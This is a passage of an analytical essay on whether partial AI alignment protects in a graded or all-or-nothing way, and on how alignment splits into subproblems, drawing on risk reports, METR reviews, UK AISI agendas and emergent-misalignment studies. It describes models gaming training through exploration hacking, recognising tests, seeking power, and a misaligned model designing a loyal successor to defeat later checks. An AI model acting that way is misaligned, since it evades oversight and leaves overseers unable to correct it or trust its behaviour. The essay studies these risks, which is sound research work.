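Companies also set different thresholds for adequate safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. The companies had different models and different evidence, so both may have been right. But a company's threshold mainly reflects how much risk it will accept, and partial alignment could become catastrophic at a very different point.

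Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted by Transformer, argues that companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the level of risk that people accept from nuclear reactors. Cutting a risk of extinction from 8% to 0.8% would save an enormous number of lives in expectation but still fall far short of that standard.

### Why a good record says little so far

A catastrophe requires a system that is both misaligned and capable of causing one. If today's systems lack that capability, their record doesn't show how much protection partial alignment would give against more capable systems.

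*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

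Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on both kinds of reason. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The second claim rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust this step from weaker to stronger systems, and the report lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among its limitations.

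A year without catastrophe is only weak evidence for a graded curve if AI systems are too weak to do much damage. Suppose someone thinks that a graded curve and an all-or-nothing one are equally likely. With weak systems, the chance of a year without catastrophe might be 99.9% under the graded curve and 99% under the all-or-nothing one. Such a year would raise the probability of the graded curve from 50% to only 50.2%. If systems were powerful enough that the chance fell to 50% under the all-or-nothing curve but stayed at 99.9% under the graded one, a year without catastrophe would raise that probability to 67%.

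The protection that limited capabilities provide may not last. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research and development.

### Evidence that could separate the curves

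The most direct evidence for an all-or-nothing curve would be a catastrophe caused by a mostly aligned system, which would come too late to be useful. Researchers can instead test whether alignment methods fail gradually. They could apply the same training method and monitoring system to a series of increasingly capable models and measure how much deliberately planted misbehaviour the monitor catches. If it caught 95%, then 90%, then 84%, that would favour a graded curve and give people time to improve the methods. A fall from 94% to 10% between one model and the next would favour a threshold, especially if it happened when models became able to recognise the tests.

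A sudden failure would strongly support Yudkowsky and Soares, but a smooth decline would be weaker evidence against them, because it would only show that no break had occurred yet. A smooth decline would count for more if the series included models that were clearly better than people at the task and there were an independent way to check their work.

Researchers could test fragility separately in simulated worlds where they know the true objective. They could give a system a slightly wrong version of that objective and let it optimise harder and harder. If small errors kept causing small losses, that would suggest a graded curve, while losses that grew without limit would suggest that value is fragile. Testing learned errors as well as deliberate omissions would show whether the critics' comparison with faces holds.

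If most of the value comes early, companies that do little alignment work should have models about as safe as those of companies that do a lot, provided the models are equally capable and have similar access to the outside world. The best evidence that alignment can tolerate error would be a near miss in which an imperfectly aligned system could have done severe and permanent harm, had reason to think the situation was real, and did only minor damage. Anthropic's four incidents are weaker evidence because the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation.

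## Argument about AI: how far does alignment divide into separate subproblems?

People who disagree about the value of partial alignment often also disagree about what its parts are. If alignment is one problem of unknown difficulty, the expected returns to research on it should be roughly logarithmic. If it is several problems, the returns depend on whether each solution adds its own benefit, all of them are needed, or one can replace another. They also depend on whether some of the problems tend to be hard when the others are.

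### How research agendas divide the work

The UK's AI Security Institute published a research agenda for its alignment team in May 2025. The team drafts a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, and then looks for gaps in it. The agenda's main example is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue with each other and honest, accurate answers are supposed to win. A developer relying on debate would have to defend four claims: that training has taught the systems to debate well, that debate rewards correct answers, that the systems will behave similarly after release, and that being right most of the time is safe enough.

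These claims form an all-required bundle, because the argument fails if any of them is false. Other parts of the agenda have the same structure. UK AISI thinks honesty is probably necessary for the safety of superintelligent systems. It doesn't think honesty is enough to make an AI trustworthy as an alignment researcher, because an honest researcher can still be wrong. It also notes that a theoretical method is useless until someone finds an efficient way to run it.

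UK AISI describes most of its open questions as "parallelizable and modular". People can therefore work on them separately, but the answers may still be useful only in combination. Separate workshops can build the parts of a spacecraft at the same time, but the spacecraft needs all of them to fly. Modularity mainly lets more people work in a field. UK AISI thinks that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of existing problems.

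Each claim can often be supported in more than one way. One gap in the case for debate is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some kinds of behaviour during training so that training can't reinforce them. Learning to read the model's internal workings might be enough to prevent this, and so might developing a better mathematical theory of how it learns.

So the safety case requires all four claims, but one successful line of research is enough to establish each claim. Suppose each claim has several independent lines of research, each with a 50% chance of working.

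| Lines of research per claim | Chance of establishing one claim | Chance of establishing all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | 75% | 32% |
| 3 | 88% | 59% |
| 4 | 94% | 77% |
| 5 | 97% | 88% |

The second line per claim adds 25 percentage points, the third 27, the fourth 19 and the fifth 11. Returns are low at first, then almost linear for a while, then diminishing.

*Our priority research areas*, from UK AISI's Alignment Project (a fund of over £15 million), instead divides the field by two goals: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try (control), and designing systems that don't try (alignment). Either would prevent the harm if it worked perfectly, so the two are alternatives in principle. But control may work only for a limited time. Roger Dearnaley, an alignment researcher who has also worked on control, expects it to be useful for systems near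 human level and almost useless against a superintelligence.

Below these goals, the Project sorts its questions by academic discipline so that specialists can find them. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* covers training dynamics, generalisation, the oversight of systems too complex for people to judge, and worst-case robustness. Some of the questions look additive, in that explaining why some training settings work better than others would help a little regardless of progress on the rest. Others depend on each other. Certain debate methods aim to guarantee honesty in all but a small fraction of cases, and the guarantee is much more useful if other researchers can limit what a system can do in the remaining ones.

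Counting the Project's headings wouldn't show how many parts alignment has, because UK AISI deliberately chose areas that it thinks the field underrates.

### Required parts that nearly add up

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) starts from what could go wrong. Outer alignment is the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Hubinger thinks developers haven't really encountered it yet, because people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly. Inner alignment is the problem of making models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. Developers have encountered this problem, but in an easy form, because the misaligned models they have found so far reveal their intentions in their written reasoning and misbehave in fake scenarios that researchers set up to test them.

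In early 2024 Hubinger described three ways inner alignment could fail and estimated the probability that each would be catastrophic. Training on text alone could produce a misaligned model (5–10%). Later training by trial and error could bring out a misaligned persona that the model had learned from text (10–15%). Training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, could favour systems that seek power (20–25%). Hubinger has since lowered the first estimate to 1–5% and still considers the third failure the most worrying.

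A good outcome requires avoiding all three threats, but with these probabilities the benefits of removing each one are nearly additive. If the threats are independent and have probabilities of 3%, 12.5% and 22.5%, the chance of avoiding them all is 66%. Removing only the first raises it to 68%, only the second to 75%, and only the third to 85%. These gains add up to about 31 of the 34 percentage points available from removing all three. Each solution is worth nearly its full amount even if nobody finds the others, because the other threats would probably not have been catastrophic anyway.

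Suppose a pessimist gives each of the three threats a 90% chance of being catastrophic. The chance of avoiding them all is then 0.1%. Removing one threat raises it to 1%, removing two raises it to 10%, and removing all three raises it to 100%, so about 90% of the benefit comes from the last solution. The optimist and the pessimist can therefore agree on what the parts are, and that a good outcome needs all of them, but still expect very different returns from working on them.

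Hubinger also recommends nine directions for research, and progress in several of them raises the returns to others. Hubinger expects the best evidence that a training method is safe to come from trying it on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Researchers could use interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, to check whether the method worked when they can't tell from behaviour alone.

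### Many layers or one missing idea

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) contrasts the search for a single dependable solution with "defence in depth", in which developers use several imperfect protections. For preventing disaster, these protections are an any-one bundle, because disaster happens only if all of them fail. Ten independent protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only once in ten billion times. If they always failed in the same situations, ten would be no better than one.

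Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance of conditions that defeat every layer, and each layer still fails 10% of the time overall. One layer leaves a 10% risk, two leave 1.8% and three leave 1.1%. More layers like these cannot bring the risk below 1%, so after the third it is better to look for a protection that works under the conditions that defeat the others.

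Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail. Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one are all cheap and suit current training methods, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly, complement each other better. Still, six of the seven techniques could fail if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai worked from theoretical arguments and call their analysis exploratory, so it shows where overlap is plausible but does not measure it.

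Layers can also fail one after another. In the comments on Hubinger's post, a critic argued that developers can check each new model using the previous aligned model, detectors that read the new model's internal activity, and monitors that read its reasoning. Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope, but pointed out that developers will probably also use each model to help design its successor. A misaligned model could design a successor that is loyal to it, and every later check that relied on that successor would then fail too.

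Dearnaley also expects alignment to need many layers. He argues that in most fields, safety comes from adding precautions, patching holes and studying failures until the result is safe enough. He expects AI to be more like nuclear power or aviation than like cryptography. He accepts that such work can depend on a scientific advance, just as engineers couldn't have made aircraft safe without understanding how air flows around them.

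Others think that alignment still lacks an advance of this kind. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues that every approach runs into the same obstacle, which most technical safety work fails to address. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities become far more general, its alignment does not generalize as far, and many of the properties that kept it safe break. On these views, alignment is a large bundle of subproblems in which one matters so much that researchers could solve all the others and still have almost none of the protection they need.

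### Comparing alignment with steam engines and Apollo

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how difficult alignment might be. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.) Hubinger thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still quite possible. In 2026 Dearnaley tried to put numbers on the scale by estimating how many person-years each project took.

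| Work | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600 to 27,000 |
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million |

The geometric mean of the range for alignment is about 10,000. Engineers had put that much work into steam-engine safety by the 1880s, when they were close to finishing. Rocket engineers reached the same total around 1950, when a Moon landing still seemed very distant. Dearnaley thinks alignment will probably take more work than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo, unless it needs a conceptual breakthrough.

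These figures are very rough. Dearnaley got most of them from language models, whose estimates differed. One of ChatGPT's estimates for alignment was 12,000 to 26,000 person-years, and one of Claude's was 5,300 to 8,700. He took the lowest and highest numbers from all the estimates. The comparison is also uneven, because the steam-engine figure covers only safety work while the Apollo figure covers all of rocketry.

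Dearnaley recognises that person-years are a poor measure of how hard a problem is when solving it depends on one idea. By his estimate, mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, fewer than engineers spent on steam-engine safety. If alignment is a problem like this, progress may depend more on who works on it and what they work on than on how many people there are.

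### Do bad behaviours come together?

The best evidence on whether the parts of alignment are independent comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning language models to write insecure code. After this training, the models also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

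*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that these models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The paper traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and is linked to the character the model plays. Suppressing this pattern during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced the same misalignment. A single internal cause can therefore produce many kinds of bad behaviour.

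In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured how closely such behaviours are linked. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, then tested for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and help with weapons of mass destruction. They excluded questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. The result was 1.63 on a scale from 1, where all eight behaviours change together, to 8, where they vary independently. Randomly shuffled data gave 7.38.

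This probably overstates the links. Domingues and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average effect, so the figure mainly compares how different models responded to the same data. Ministral-3-14B became much worse on almost every behaviour, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. The behaviours may therefore move together partly because fine-tuning affects some models more than others.

Deception and help with weapons varied most independently of the other behaviours. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions researchers usually ask. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed substantially on at least one behaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, although the fine-tuning had made them more discriminatory.

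Links between behaviours can help developers as well as harm them, because correcting one behaviour can partly correct others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 41%. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest then lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%.

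The effect may be less stable than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in response length. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment varied across questions.

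If the links are real, listing eight bad behaviours as eight separate subproblems is misleading. Suppose a developer needs to control all eight and has a 50% chance of controlling each. The chance of success is 0.4% if the outcomes are independent, and 50% if the developer always controls either all eight or none.

### Linked behaviours and linked research

Emergent misalignment shows that behaviours can change together inside a model, but not that the research problems are equally hard or that solving one makes another easier. Conversely, two behaviours might have separate causes while progress on both requires the same method, which nobody has developed yet.

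The shape of the returns also depends on how closely the difficulties of the subproblems are linked. If they are linked, expected returns can be roughly logarithmic even when there is no benefit until every subproblem is solved. The "hard core" would be one source of shared difficulty. Another could be how well AI systems do alignment research, since developers hope to use them on every subproblem.

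There is little direct evidence about how the difficulties of different alignment subproblems are related. Dearnaley notes that researchers discovered emergent misalignment in February 2025, and that by June several teams had published explanations of it and ways to reverse it. Debate has a more persistent problem, which is that a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially long to refute. Two examples can't establish how closely the difficulties are linked. Better evidence would come from forecasting the effort that many subproblems need and checking whether the forecasts are wrong by similar factors.

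### What another 1,000 person-years would achieve

Suppose people have put 10,000 person-years into alignment and a funder can pay for 1,000 more. In the threshold model, take the difficulty to be log-uniform between 10,000 and 3.5 million, the middle of the Apollo estimate. The extra work then adds

ln(11,000/10,000) / ln(3,500,000/10,000) = 0.0953/5.86 = 1.6%

to the chance of a solution. The lower limit matters a great deal here. If alignment needed at least 15,000 person-years, the low estimate for steam-engine safety, the next 1,000 would add nothing.

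Dearnaley also guesses that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding the more routine work. If these figures measure visible progress, and progress is proportional to effort, the whole job takes between 50,000 and 100,000 person-years, and another 1,000 complete 1% to 2% of it. If benefit is also proportional to progress, those 1,000 person-years deliver 1% to 2% of the value.

The two answers are close by coincidence. After total effort z, the threshold model gives a marginal return of about 1/(5.86z), or 0.17/z. If a share s of the work is visibly done, the proportional model gives s/z. The two agree when s is about 17%, which is within Dearnaley's range. If he had judged alignment to be 1% done, the proportional model would have given 0.1%.

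The answer differs again if alignment is a bundle of parts that are all required. Suppose it resembles the earlier project with a hundred independent parts, scaled up so that the expected total is about 100,000 person-years. The chance that the next 1,000 person-years will finish every part is then far below one in a billion. The table compares the models as work proceeds, using a total of 100,000 person-years for the proportional model as well.

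| Person-years so far | Threshold, as forecast at 10,000 | Threshold, if still unsolved | Proportional progress | 100 parts, all required, as forecast at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1% | practically zero |
| 25,000 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1% | practically zero |
| 50,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 90,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% | 2.2% |

Each figure is the expected share of the full value that the next 1,000 person-years would add. In the threshold model, this share falls as effort accumulates. In the proportional model, it stays constant until the job is finished, and in the all-required bundle, it becomes large only near the end. Even if a funder can't tell these models apart today, the advice that follows from each would be very different after another 80,000 person-years.

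Dearnaley's forecast relies on progress being proportional to total effort. He expects total effort to grow about two and a half times in five years, which would take alignment from 10% done to 25%, or from 20% to 50%. In the threshold model, the same increase in effort has a 16% chance of producing a solution. But Dearnaley also expects a long final stage of painstaking work, as there was with steam engines and Apollo. If the early parts are easier, the next 1,000 person-years would achieve less than the proportional model predicts.
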